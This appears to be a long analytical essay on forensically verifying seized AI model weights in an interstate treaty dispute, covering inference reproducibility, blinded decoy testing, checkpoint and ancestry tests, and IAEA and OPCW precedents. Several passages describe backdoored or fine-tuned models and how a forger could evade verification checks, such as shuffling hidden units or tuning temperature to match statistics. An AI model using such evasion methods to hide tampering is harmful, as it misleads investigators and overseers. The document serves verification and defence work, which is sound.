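Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a public model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

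The researchers then replaced the usual routines with "batch-invariant" ones, which add numbers in the same order for every batch size. All 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the change increased the time to generate 1,000 short answers from 26 seconds to 42.

The differences between the Feynman answers would hardly matter to a test of dangerous knowledge, but changing the computing set-up can also change test scores. Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at temperature zero in 12 set-ups, combining two types of accelerator, two or four accelerators, and three batch sizes. On a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, one model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so a few changed answers account for much of this spread. But an accusation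 might also depend on a small set of difficult questions, and a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens before it answers has many chances to diverge.

Higher precision made divergence much less common. For the same model on a larger set of mathematics problems, over 90% of the examples diverged in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in FP32, which uses four bytes per number. In FP32, the model in the invented case would double in size to 4 TB and fill 50 accelerators of 80 GB instead of 25. Yuan and colleagues' method, LayerCast, avoids most of the extra memory use by storing the weights in two bytes and converting them to four just before each calculation. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of examples diverged.

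Software for exact repetition has improved quickly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used serving program. In tests of 50 trials each, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt, while the deterministic mode always produced one. The deterministic mode was about 34% slower on average. It also supports seeds, so laboratories can repeat random answers. At that time it worked only for models that use all their weights on every token, with at most two accelerators sharing a layer, which is far too few for a model with a trillion parameters.

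By June 2026, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* had reported exact agreement for a broader range of models, including some from the Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families. This required the same accelerator model, software versions, number format, calculation routines and division of work among accelerators. *BlockLock* (2026) also claims exact results only within one fixed set-up, and counts each accelerator generation as a separate set-up.

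Exact agreement across different chips is harder. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that LayerCast makes different chips agree only most of the time, because they still add numbers in different orders. The paper's own method, ReproFuse, gave identical results on three generations of Nvidia accelerators, but only for a model's linear layers, which are part of the calculation. A state that cannot buy Nvidia chips, or does not trust them, will want a laboratory that uses other chips.

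Slow software is a smaller problem for a laboratory than for a company with millions of users. *LLM-42* (2026) found that batch-invariant routines ran matrix multiplication 63% below normal speed, and suggests that this may be why people use deterministic software mainly for debugging and verification. A dispute between states calls for verification, and waiting three days instead of one for results would make little difference.

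### Comparing probabilities on a fixed text

Laboratories with different hardware can compare probabilities instead of answers. They give the model the same prepared text and record the probability it assigns to each token that actually comes next. Because the text is fixed, a rounding difference at token 103 can't send the rest in another direction. If the text has N tokens and laboratories A and B record the probabilities p_A and p_B for each token x_i, their average difference is

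D = (1/N) Σ |p_A(x_i) − p_B(x_i)|

This measure is steady partly because most next tokens are easy to predict. Suppose only two tokens are plausible and the first has probability p. A small error δ in the difference between their scores changes p by about p(1 − p)δ. If δ is 0.1, a probability of 50% changes by 2.5 percentage points, but a probability of 99% changes by only 0.1 percentage points.

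Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Beyond Reproducibility*. They ran four models 50 times in each set-up on three types of Nvidia accelerator and Huawei's Ascend 910, with different questions in the same batch. About 90% of the recorded probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5%. These figures make the method look slightly more reliable than it is, because they cover the ten most likely tokens at each position, most of which had almost no chance of being chosen. Probabilities between 20% and 80% varied noticeably.

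The variation was about the same size on the Nvidia and Huawei chips, which is encouraging for a dispute between states that use different suppliers. But Fu and colleagues tested models of at most 12 billion parameters, each on a single accelerator. Yuan and colleagues saw more variation with four accelerators than with two, so a trillion-parameter model spread over dozens of chips may vary more.

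The two studies measured different things and got opposite results on batch size. Fu and colleagues changed the other questions in the batch and found more variation in larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues changed the hardware and found more in smaller ones. Laboratories should therefore fix the batch size, and preferably the whole batch, instead of assuming that a small batch is safer.

To decide how large D may be, each laboratory can first run a public model of similar design on its own equipment. The differences between these honest runs show how much variation to tolerate. Karvonen and colleagues set their thresholds this way, by pooling results from all the set-ups they considered acceptable. However, a more varied pool makes small deviations harder to detect. When they pooled two types of accelerator, they had trouble telling a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 in one "mixture of experts"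 model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. A trillion-parameter model is probably also a mixture of experts, so the public model should be one too.

Karvonen and colleagues' method can also check text that somebody else has already generated. Many serving programs choose a token by adding random noise to each score:

s_i = ℓ_i + T g_i

Here ℓ_i is the model's score for token i, T is the temperature and g_i is noise calculated from the seed. The program picks the token with the highest s_i. A checker with the same seed gets the same noise, so it can recalculate every s_i and measure how far the published token falls below the highest. A gap of zero means the checker would have chosen the same token, and a very small gap suggests rounding. In the tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and 300 tokens were enough to detect almost every model compressed to four bits per weight.

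A laboratory can use this method on the transcripts that the seizing party published. If an official rewrote a mild answer to make it sound dangerous, the changed tokens will probably have large shortfalls. The method requires the seizing party to have recorded its settings and, unless the temperature was zero, its seeds. A selective report would still pass, because every token would be genuine. For example, a government could publish only the one alarming answer out of 500.

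Laboratories therefore still need to generate answers of their own to find out how often the model does what the seizing party claims. Suppose that each laboratory asks 400 questions and the model gives forbidden help on 60% of them. Random sampling alone gives each score a standard error of at most

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 400) = 0.024

or 2.4 percentage points, provided that the laboratories use different seeds. The standard error of the difference between two laboratories is at most 3.5 points, so a gap of five points would be unremarkable and a gap of 20 would need an explanation.

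### Registering the protocol and choosing the laboratories

The parties should write the protocol before anyone knows the results and leave a timestamped copy with a neutral body. It has to contain the questions, the settings, the scoring rules and the tolerance for D, along with the number of answers per question. Otherwise the seizing party could try many tests and report only the worst result. If a harmless model has a 5% chance of failing any one test, and the tests are independent, its chance of failing at least one of 20 is

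1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Registration also prevents the accused state from deciding afterwards that the questions were unfair. Questions about weapons may be dangerous to publish, so the parties can publish only the protocol's hash. Human graders should score the answers without knowing which model or laboratory produced them, because people can reasonably disagree about what counts as expert help.

To choose three laboratories, each side could name one from an agreed list and the neutral body could name the third. Each side could also strike a few names from the list first. The accused state may refuse to take part, since naming a laboratory gives the exercise some legitimacy. If it does, the neutral body should choose that laboratory itself and record that it offered the state the choice.

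### Coded packages and decoys

A laboratory that knows which model it is testing may find what it expects or what its government wants. The neutral body can reduce this risk by giving each laboratory five packages labelled A to E. One contains the seized model and four contain decoys that lack the alleged ability. The laboratory runs the registered tests on all five without seeing the seizing party's scores, then names the package that shows the behaviour described in the accusation.

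If a laboratory guesses, it picks the right package with probability 1/5. If three laboratories guess independently, the probability that all of them succeed is

(1/5)³ = 1/125

or 0.8%. The neutral body must shuffle the labels separately for each laboratory, so that they can't agree to answer "C". The standard should be all three, because at least two of three guessing laboratories would succeed in 13 trials out of 125, or about 10%. A second round with new labels would reduce the chance of complete success by guessing to 1 in 15,625.

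If the tests reveal nothing and the laboratories are only guessing, the probability that all three succeed is 1/125. This is not the probability that the accusation is false. Complete success shows that the presented file behaves as the seizing party reported, which answers the charge that the tests were misreported. It does not show where the file came from, since all three laboratories would also pick out a planted model.

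Good decoys are hard to make. They need the same size, layer structure and file format as the seized model, or a technician could tell them apart from it without running anything. The easiest method is to train copies of the seized model a little further until they no longer give the forbidden help. The accused state's experts should approve the decoys or supply some, because the state may otherwise object that its rival made them badly on purpose. Five packages come to 10 TB per laboratory. The decoys need the same protection against leaks as the original, because a thief might be able to restore the ability that the extra training removed.

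In the inspection version, both governments know the root hash R, so a laboratory could also identify the seized model by recalculating R. The neutral body can prevent this by consistently reordering units inside each model, which changes the hashes but leaves the calculation the same apart from rounding. After the laboratories have reported, the neutral body restores the original order in front of both sides and shows that the root hash is R. A laboratory with secret access to another copy could still identify the model by comparing behaviour, so supervision remains necessary.

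Blinding can't stop a laboratory from failing on purpose. A laboratory named by the accused state could claim that all five models look harmless. A sixth package can expose this if it holds a different model whose dangerous ability both sides have already confirmed. Everyone knows the sixth package's label, so it doesn't change the odds for the other five. Under the registered rules, a laboratory's results don't count if it misses the known ability.

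### Reports and disagreements

Each laboratory should send a signed report to the neutral body before it learns what the others found. The neutral body opens all the reports together. If they disagree, the laboratories can look for the cause in a fixed order:

1. They recalculate the hashes of the packages they received. A difference from the neutral body's list means a damaged or wrong file.
2. They compare the token numbers they sent to the model. A difference points to the tokenizer or the template.
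3. They compare probabilities on the fixed text. A value of D above the tolerance points to precision, software or hardware.
4. They compare the generated answers and the graders' scores. If everything before this agreed, the likely causes are sampling and grading.

A laboratory that finds a fault can correct it and repeat the test once, and both results go into the record. If nobody finds a fault, a fourth laboratory, named in the protocol, runs the disputed part. The protocol should forbid averaging the scores, since an average of 60% and 10% matches neither result. If the fourth laboratory does not resolve the disagreement, the finding is "not reproduced", and the dissenting report appears in full beside the others.

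### What chemical laboratories can teach

Chemical inspectors already have a system for choosing laboratories. According to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, any laboratory in a member state can apply to analyse samples for the organisation. It must pass regular proficiency tests and meet accredited quality standards, usually ISO 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories. The proficiency tests, which are accredited separately under ISO 17043, cover sample preparation, analysis, chain of custody and reporting. Environmental and biomedical samples have separate test schemes.

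If a laboratory fails a proficiency test, the OPCW may suspend or withdraw its designation, and the laboratory can then no longer receive authentic samples. Designated laboratories work under strict confidentiality agreements, and the OPCW does not publicly disclose which of them contribute to a particular case. This makes it harder for a government to pressure them. If the accused state chooses one of the laboratories, it will know the name of at least that one, which weakens this protection.

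A similar system for AI models could start from the same accreditation, since ISO/IEC 27037 lists ISO/IEC 17025 among the documents needed to apply it. It would also need proficiency tests designed for models. An organiser could send each laboratory several versions of a public model, such as an exact copy, one compressed to four bits per weight and one with the wrong template, and ask the laboratory to tell them apart. To test custody, the organiser could send a drive with a broken seal or a manifest that omits a file, and see whether the laboratory notices before running anything.

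Some packages should contain nothing suspicious. According to an OPCW poster on sampling, false positives are among the biggest challenges in chemical analysis because they damage the credibility of the results. A model-testing laboratory that found dangerous abilities in every package would be useless for the same reason. The proficiency tests described in the poster are annual, but model laboratories might need them more often because serving software changes so quickly.

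Chemical laboratories can compare an unknown substance with a known one, an advantage that would be difficult to copy for AI models. The OPCW maintains a database with measurements of more than 5,000 chemicals, which outside experts check and member states' representatives approve. AI laboratories could build a library of public models and the probabilities they assign to fixed texts, but there is no equivalent reference sample for "expert help with a forbidden weapon". States would have to agree on example answers and how to grade them.

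Equipment and staffing could also limit the choice of laboratories, because each one needs enough accelerators to run a trillion-parameter model and staff who can keep the model secure. Few neutral states may have such a laboratory at first. The OPCW helps candidate laboratories with training and pairs laboratories for staff exchanges, but it warns that the time needed for designation varies. It would be better for states to start qualifying laboratories before any dispute, because a laboratory that qualifies only after an accusation will look as if somebody chose it for the verdict it was expected to give.

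## Testing whether the weights were changed before the first hash

Three laboratories can all test the same forgery and agree on every result, because they all start from the file that was first hashed. In the covert version of the invented case, an intelligence service may have held that file alone for months, and the accused state will not accept the service's own logs and seals from that period as proof that the weights are unchanged. Better evidence comes from the structure of the weights and from records the seizing party does not control, such as answers the developer's public service gave before the seizure.

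### What each kind of forgery requires

The accused state may claim that its rival altered a genuine model, substituted another existing model or fabricated one from nothing. Fabrication is by far the most expensive. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token, training a trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens takes

(6 × 10¹²) × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶

operations. The cluster of 256 accelerators that could retrain a copied model in about ten minutes would need 37 years. A cluster of 100,000 would finish in five weeks, but a government that used one for a forgery would have to keep everyone who worked on it quiet.

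| Charge | What the forger needs | Computing | Weakness of the forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alteration | A genuine copy and some new training text | Minutes on a few hundred accelerators | The developer still has the original |
| Substitution | Another model of about the right size | Almost none | Somebody may recognise the model |
| Fabrication | Training data, engineers and a very large cluster | Weeks on 100,000 accelerators | Many people know, and nothing ties the model to the accused developer |

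A state that already has a suitable model can easily substitute it for the one it seized. If the substitute is public, anyone can identify it by comparing tensor hashes or the weights themselves. If it is the state's own secret model, the state has to give it to foreign laboratories and possibly to its rival.

An accusation that the weights were altered is therefore more likely. Training a genuine copy on ten million tokens of new text takes one two-millionth of the compute used for the full run, and the altered model keeps the developer's architecture, tokenizer and general abilities.

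The charge is awkward for the accused state, though, because making it means conceding that the seizing party obtained a real model. The obvious way to prove the charge is to produce the original weights. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include comparison with a known good baseline among the techniques open to an investigator with full access. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes one such comparison, which subtracts a trusted reference copy's weights from the suspect model's and looks for the token that the difference affects most. In the invented case, only the accused developer can supply a reference copy, and doing so would confirm that the model exists. The seizing party could also object that the developer had doctored the copy.

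### Comparing the weights with earlier answers

If the developer offered the model to the public, then customers, researchers and benchmarking companies may have kept its answers. A laboratory can check these answers token by token to see whether the seized weights would have produced the same text, as it does with the seizing party's own transcripts.

Suppose that rounding makes a genuine copy disagree on 0.2% of tokens and that an altered copy disagrees on 2%. Over 10,000 tokens, the expected numbers of disagreements are 20 and 200. If the disagreements are independent, their standard deviations are

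√(10,000 × 0.002 × 0.998) ≈ 4.5

√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14

A threshold of 80 is 13 standard deviations above the first number and more than eight below the second, so the chance of a wrong verdict in either direction is less than one in a billion.

The two rates are invented, but published measurements suggest that they are realistic for small models. Karvonen and colleagues used the original random seeds to check tokens from unaltered copies of two 8-billion-parameter models, and at least 99% showed no measurable gap. The mixture-of-experts model in the same tests was noisier. When one type of accelerator generated its text and another checked it, 1% of tokens had a gap of at least 0.61, which is too large to dismiss as a near-tie. The study also found that minor faults in a service often left over 95% of tokens unchanged.

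If 2% of tokens mismatched for a genuine copy and 5% for an altered one, the expected numbers of mismatches in 10,000 tokens would be 200 and 500, which are far apart. But the laboratory has to know the rate for genuine copies on its own equipment. If that rate varies from 1% to 4% depending on the chip, a result of 4% could come from either kind of copy.

Detecting subtle faults takes more text than the 300 tokens that were enough to detect compression to four bits. With the two smaller models, Karvonen and colleagues typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect compression of the data a model stores about earlier tokens. They did not test the method on weights that had been trained further, so these figures do not show how well it would detect further training, which is the alteration the accused state is likely to allege.

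An alteration that acts only on rare inputs would pass this test. Suppose it changes the answer to one question in a million, and the 10,000 tokens come from 20 answers of 500 tokens each. The chance that it affects any of the 20 is about 0.002%. Even with 100,000 saved answers, the chance is only about 10%.

### Problems with saved answers

Public services rarely reveal their random seeds, so the simplest solution is to use answers that a customer requested at temperature zero, which need no seed. For other answers, a laboratory can calculate how improbable the recorded tokens are on average under the seized weights. Karvonen and colleagues found that this method needs five to ten times as much text to detect some faults, including compression. The average is also easy to manipulate. When they adjusted a compressed model's temperature until its average matched the original's, detection fell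 nearly to chance. A seizing party free to guess the service's temperature might make an altered model fit in the same way.

Services usually put a hidden system prompt before the customer's question, which also complicates the test. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies that served the public model Llama 3.1 8B, and compared about half a million tokens per company with their own copy. Groq's answers were close to those of the uncompressed model, and SiliconFlow's fit the compressed version it advertised. Answers from Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more, and the researchers think an older prompt template explains much of this. In a dispute between states, the same harmless difference could look like tampering. If the seizing party copied the serving code and settings, it can test the weights with the right template.

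Records of a model's activations, the internal calculations it makes while generating text, would give a much stronger signal if they existed. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) saves the 128 largest numbers in the last hidden layer for every 32 tokens, compressed to 258 bytes. A checker with the weights recalculates these numbers and compares them. In tests with different accelerators and software, at most 28 of the 128 differed in rough size when the model was the same, and at least 125 differed when it was not. With a threshold of 38, the check had no false positives or false negatives. Adding a short instruction to praise tacos in every response was enough to make the check fail.

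A developer would have to run TOPLOC before the seizure and leave the summaries with an outsider, because anyone who holds the weights can calculate the summaries later. Ong and colleagues warn that small changes from fine-tuning are significantly harder to detect than the use of a different model.

The test should count only answers that a third party saved and dated before the seizure, because the seizing party could generate text with its altered model and present it as an old answer from the service. A careful forger could also adjust the altered model until it reproduced public transcripts, so the neutral body should wait until it has the first hash, then ask customers and researchers for answers they have never published.

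Knowing when the service changed models also helps. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to detect changes from outside using few tokens. The monitor sends prompts for which several next tokens tie for the highest probability. At minimum temperature the service picks among the tied tokens at random, so repeating a prompt reveals which tokens are tied. If a new token appears in a later round, or an old one stops appearing, the model has probably changed. An independent organisation that ran this test every day could show which saved answers came from the same version.

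A close match on unpublished answers practically rules out fabrication and substitution by an unrelated model, and it makes a clumsy alteration unlikely. A forger could still train the model to change a few rare answers while keeping its ordinary ones. A mismatch proves less, because the original answers may have come from another checkpoint, a compressed version or an unknown prompt. If the developer never deployed the model, as may well be the case for one that breaks an agreement, outsiders have no answers to compare. The intelligence service may have copied internal transcripts along with the weights, but it could have altered those too.

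### Model version attestation

A customer's saved answer doesn't establish which weights produced it, even if the customer also saved the name of the model version. The developer chose that name and may have replaced the weights without changing it, or sent the question to a different model.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun want to fill this gap with model version attestation, a timestamped link between an answer and the exact model, settings and documents used to produce it. In their hypothetical case of the financial adviser's assistant, the regulator keeps transcripts and version names, but then learns that the provider has already updated the model.

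For seized weights, the most useful attestation would contain the root hash of the weights that produced the answer. An examiner could then use that hash as a reference hash and compare it with the first hash, instead of counting disagreements. This comparison would detect even an alteration that affected only one question in a billion.

A developer's signature alone would not be enough, since a developer in breach of an agreement could sign a harmless decoy. The accelerator could instead measure the weights it loads and sign the result, provided both states trust the chip's maker. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that the European Union's AI Act already requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. They read this as a step towards attestation, but the Act does not define an attestation mechanism.

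Until it exists, statistical matching is a partial substitute. An unrelated model will not reproduce 99.8% of 10,000 unpublished tokens by chance, so a match can identify the weights even when the version label is wrong. A match can't show which documents or tools the service used.

### Checkpoints, optimizer state and training logs

In a genuine training run, each checkpoint follows from the previous one through a calculation that another laboratory can repeat with the same data and settings. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed hashing the training data in a tree and letting a checker choose which steps between checkpoints to repeat, since repeating the whole run is often infeasible.

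The quickest test compares the two copies of each weight in a full checkpoint and needs no training data. Rounding the four-byte copy should give the two-byte copy exactly. If a forger changes only the two-byte weights, the copies won't match, and a laboratory can find the mismatch in one pass through the 14 TB.

The optimizer state allows a second test. In the common optimizer Adam, one running average follows the formula

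m_t = β m_{t−1} + (1 − β) g_t

where g_t is the direction in which the latest batch of data pushes the weight, and β is usually about 0.9. The average is therefore dominated by the last few dozen batches. An examiner who has the log and those batches can recalculate the pushes approximately and see whether they fit. If somebody fine-tuned the weights on other text and left the old averages in place, the optimizer state and the weights would belong to different moments in training.

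A more demanding test repeats part of the training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) sets out a protocol in which the developer supplies the data, settings and checkpoints. Roughly, the checker

1. confirms that the series of checkpoints ends in the presented weights,
2. selects suspicious segments of training and adds some at random,
3. retrains each segment from its starting checkpoint and measures how far the result is from the recorded one.

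If the distance exceeds a tolerance ε, the checker investigates further or rejects the record. The tolerance allows for rounding in honest reruns, but an alteration small enough to fall within it could go undetected.

The choice of segments affects what the test can catch. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which discusses a similar scheme called proof-of-learning, mentions a rule of thumb that picks the pairs of checkpoints with the largest changes in weights, but adds that no method at the time had a formal guarantee against a faked history. The rule could miss ten million tokens of fine-tuning, which might cause one of the smallest changes in the series. An examiner of seized weights should therefore always include the last segment, where a forger who started from the finished model would have done the fine-tuning.

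Suppose the developer saved 300 evenly spaced checkpoints over 20 trillion tokens. Each segment between checkpoints covers 67 billion tokens and takes 4 × 10²³ operations to repeat, or just under three days on 4,096 accelerators. Its text takes up about 270 GB at four bytes per token, which inspectors could copy in under four minutes at 10 Gbit/s. They would also need the full checkpoint from the start of the segment, including its optimizer state. A team that can take only one full checkpoint may therefore do better to take the one before the final weights than the final one.

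Scher and Thiergart consider such partial reruns for treaty verification, in a data centre that both sides trust. They believe the reruns could verify practically every property of a training run, but they assume that the operator hands over the records. A covert team has only what it managed to copy, which may not include any training data.

If it did copy a log of the order in which the model read its data, examiners can test the log against the weights without repeating any training. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, exploit the fact that language models remember recent training text better than older text. They take a sample of training examples x_i, with positions t_i in the training order, and calculate

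ρ( log[μ(x_i) / μ₀(x_i)], t_i )

Here μ is the probability the tested model gives an example, μ₀ is the probability from an unrelated model, and ρ is the rank correlation. Dividing by μ₀ corrects for text to which any model would give a high probability. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so an unrelated model's probabilities should not correlate with the order of the data. For all but six of the more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the public Pythia and OLMo models, the probability of such a strong correlation arising by chance was about 1 in 100 million or less.

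Kuditipudi and colleagues designed the test to show that one developer has used another's model, but it would work equally well for checking whether a seized log belongs to the seized weights, and an invented log would fail it. However, the test can't reveal fine-tuning, the usual kind of alteration, because the correlation survives it.

A second version of the test needs only text from the suspected model. The examiner repeats the last 1% or so of the training several times from a late checkpoint, with the data in a different order, and checks whether the text is more probable under the original model than under the retrained ones. A few hundred tokens can be enough. This could link a seized training run to a public service that uses a further-trained version of the same model. For a trillion parameters, each repetition would take over a week on the 4,096 accelerators, so a laboratory would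 want good reasons before running the test.

If the artefacts are consistent, crude editing and complete fabrication are unlikely, because the easiest way to produce a convincing training history is to carry out the training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* suggests that it may be very difficult to find a second legitimate history that leads to the same weights. But even a unique history does not show who carried out the last step. A forger could start from a genuine full checkpoint, train it on dangerous text, save the new optimizer state and add matching entries to the log. The altered checkpoint and its records would pass every test because the extra training really happened.

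To attribute that last stage, examiners need dated records from elsewhere, such as the snapshots of chip memory that Shavit proposed. If a snapshot from the developer's own chips matched the final stage, it would show that the training took place there. Scher and Thiergart think this kind of logging could take one to five years to develop. In an inspection, hosts and inspectors can record all the checkpoints and logs in the same countersigned manifest, so the seizing party cannot add a stage later.

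This evidence exists even if the model was never deployed, so it is especially useful for a secret model. The covert service has to copy it at the same time as the weights, because the developer may delete old checkpoints once it suspects an intrusion.

### Common ancestry with released models

Developers often build several models from one set of trained weights. If the accused developer has released a model that may be related to the seized one, examiners can test whether both came from the same weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether two models began from separate random weights.

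The test relies on the order of the hidden units, the intermediate numbers that each layer calculates. This order does not affect the output. It comes from the random starting weights, and ordinary training treats every position alike. Unit 17 in one model will therefore resemble unit 17 in an unrelated model only by chance, but it will still resemble unit 17 in a fine-tuned copy of the same model.

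For each of the h units in a layer of the first model, the researchers find the most similar partner in the second, with no partner used twice. If d_i is the difference between the position of unit i and that of its partner, the rank correlation is

r = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / [h(h² − 1)]

With five units whose partners are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4, the sum is 2 and r is 0.9. With partners 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2, the sum is 26 and r is −0.3. Five units could give a high r by chance, but with 10,000 units, chance values have a standard deviation of about 0.01, so an r of 0.9 would be overwhelming evidence of common ancestry. The test converts each layer's r into a p-value, the probability of an r at least that high if the models are independent, and combines the layers' p-values with a standard formula.

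Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture. They identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of the models, Llemma, descends from Llama 2 and was trained on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2. The hypothetical alteration used only ten million tokens.

The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model whose origin was in question, to Meta's Llama 2-70B. It found no significant link between Llama 2-70B and the later Llama 3.1-70B, which are independent (p = 0.57).

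The test found no sign of common ancestry between two models even though the researchers had trained them on the same data with the same method, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. Comparing outputs was much less reliable. For example, CodeLlama's answers differed more from those of its parent, Llama 2, than some unrelated models' answers did.

A forger can defeat the simple test by shuffling the hidden units. The neutral body's reordering for the blind tests would also defeat it, so examiners must run the simple test on the original files. Zhu and colleagues have a more robust version that matches hidden units between the two models twice, using two parts of each layer that have to keep the same order, and checks whether the two matchings agree. It still worked after they retrained whole layers from scratch. It also works on models of different sizes, and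 they used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1-8B had gone into the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. Its results behave like p-values, but no proof guarantees its error rate.

Two papers from 2026 describe other methods. *Transformers Are Born Biased* uses traces of the random starting weights. It compared Llama-2-7B with versions fine-tuned on between 5 million and 500 billion tokens, and the p-value was about 10⁻⁴¹ for the version with the least extra training. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* summarises certain weight matrices by their singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions. Shuffling the rows of a matrix does not change these values. The method separated related from unrelated models after fine-tuning, compression and pruning.

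That method uses a similarity score called CKA to compare its summaries. *FNF* (2026) reports that CKA gave high scores to models that were clearly unrelated. This problem may not affect singular values, but examiners should publish the scores of known unrelated pairs beside any score they rely on. Watermarks, which are deliberate ownership marks, are no safer, since Edwards and colleagues observe that people can tamper with or forge them.

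Proof of common ancestry rules out fabrication from scratch and substitution by an unrelated model, but it does not rule out alteration. If the related model is public, the proof also does not establish that the developer made the weights, because a forger could have downloaded the public model and trained it further.

Timing can remove this doubt. Suppose the seizing party lodges its first hash in March, and the developer publishes a new model in September. If the seized weights are related to the September model but not to anything public before March, the seizing party must have had access to unreleased weights. An intelligence service that can wait a few months before making its accusation may therefore gain evidence that it could not have fabricated.

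A lack of common ancestry does not clear the accused state. Developers often start a new generation of models from new random weights, and Zhu and colleagues count a model as independent if it only learned to imitate another model's answers. If the developer has never released a related model, examiners can still compare the seized weights with models from the seizing party's own companies. A match would show that the file was planted. The lack of a match would weaken the charge of planting, but the seizing party could have withheld a model that would have matched.

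### Which accusations survive suspicion

Known tests may miss hidden behaviour that somebody has planted in a model. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that some comparisons of outputs detect such behaviour only through the traces it leaves when the model is run on ordinary text.

Even if the accused state were right that the weights were altered, some accusations could still be true. Suppose the seizing party took a genuine model and trained it further on ten million tokens about a forbidden weapon. The model's output about the weapon would be worthless as evidence against the developer, but the developer would still have breached the limit by training a trillion-parameter model.

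| Accusation | If somebody altered a genuine model | If somebody planted another model |
|---|---|---|
| The model exceeds the agreed size | Still true, unless the forger enlarged it | True of the file, but not of the accused developer |
| Its training exceeded the agreed amount of computing | Still true, since fine-tuning adds very little | Somebody exceeded it, perhaps in another country |
| It shares an ancestor with the developer's models | Still true | False, unless the forger started from a public release |
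| It gives expert help with one forbidden weapon | Possibly false | Proves nothing about the accused developer |

Probability gives the same answer. Let B be the demonstration of the dangerous behaviour, G the hypothesis that the file is genuine and A the hypothesis that the seizing party altered it to produce B. A competent forger makes sure that the demonstration works, so Pr(B | A) is close to 1 and

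Pr(B | G) / Pr(B | A) ≤ 1, or very nearly so.

However alarming the demonstration is, it therefore can't raise the odds that the file is genuine by much. If few genuine models would show the behaviour, the demonstration lowers those odds.

A forger could make a model look larger by adding weights that do nothing, although laboratories can detect this by removing groups of weights and measuring how much worse the model performs. The amount of training is harder to establish than size because it isn't recorded in the weights. Examiners can estimate it by comparing the model's general abilities with those of public models whose training is known, or calculate it from logs that pass the consistency tests. An estimate from abilities might support a claim that the developer exceeded the limit tenfold, but is unlikely to be precise enough to support a claim that it did so by 20%.

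Broad abilities are also more convincing than a single one, because teaching a model one dangerous procedure takes little text, while raising its performance across mathematics, programming and several sciences takes a great deal of training. A seizing party that wants to accuse its rival of a specific dangerous behaviour therefore needs a reference hash or an attested answer from before the seizure. It can support an accusation about scale without either, if tests of ancestry or unpublished answers connect the model to the developer.

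## How states have accepted or rejected contested evidence

No government appears to have publicly accused another on the basis of seized weights, so nobody knows how other states would judge them. But governments have argued for decades over secret documents and chemical samples, and accused states have often replied that the evidence was forged, planted or improperly collected. The covert version of the hypothetical case most resembles a dispute over Iran, in which the IAEA had to decide whether to believe files from an intelligence service.

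### The "alleged studies" documents

In 2005 a member state told the IAEA about the files, which described work in Iran on "green salt" (an intermediate product in uranium processing), on high explosives, and on fitting a new payload into the nose of a missile. In a 2008 Raw Story article republished by Common Dreams, the journalist Gareth Porter reported that American intelligence had acquired the collection in 2004. It consisted mostly of files allegedly stolen from an Iranian researcher's laptop. The United States refused to say who had brought them out, so outsiders could not examine the early part of the chain of custody.

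An annex to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011) explains how the agency judged the documents. The table's last column adds the obvious limit of each check.

| Check | What the agency did or found | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Internal consistency | Over a thousand pages of letters, reports, slides, videos and drawings fitted together and showed work progressing over time | A well-funded forger can be consistent too |
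| Questions to the supplier | It met the supplying state several times and asked about its forensic tests and underlying sources | The supplier had tested its own evidence |
| Other states | More than ten member states gave information on purchases, travel, finances and explosives manufacture | Friendly intelligence services may share a source |
| Interviews | People involved in relevant activities gave matching dates and technical details | Witnesses have motives of their own |
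| Its own findings | Satellite images, published papers, inspections and Iran's statements | Some of the work also had non-nuclear uses |

The ten states' information is stronger evidence if it was independent. Suppose each state's information is twice as likely to exist if the accusation is true as if it is false. Ten independent sources would multiply the odds that the accusation is true by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, but ten services repeating one informant would only double them. The agency called its sources independent, but it did not name the states, so readers of the annex could not check this.

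For some claims, the agency did much more than count sources. States had told it that Iran had received help from a foreign explosives expert who had worked in another country's nuclear weapon programme. The agency read his publications, met him, and confirmed by three separate routes that he was in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002. This did not establish what he did there, and Iran's official reason for his visit was to make tiny diamonds with explosives.

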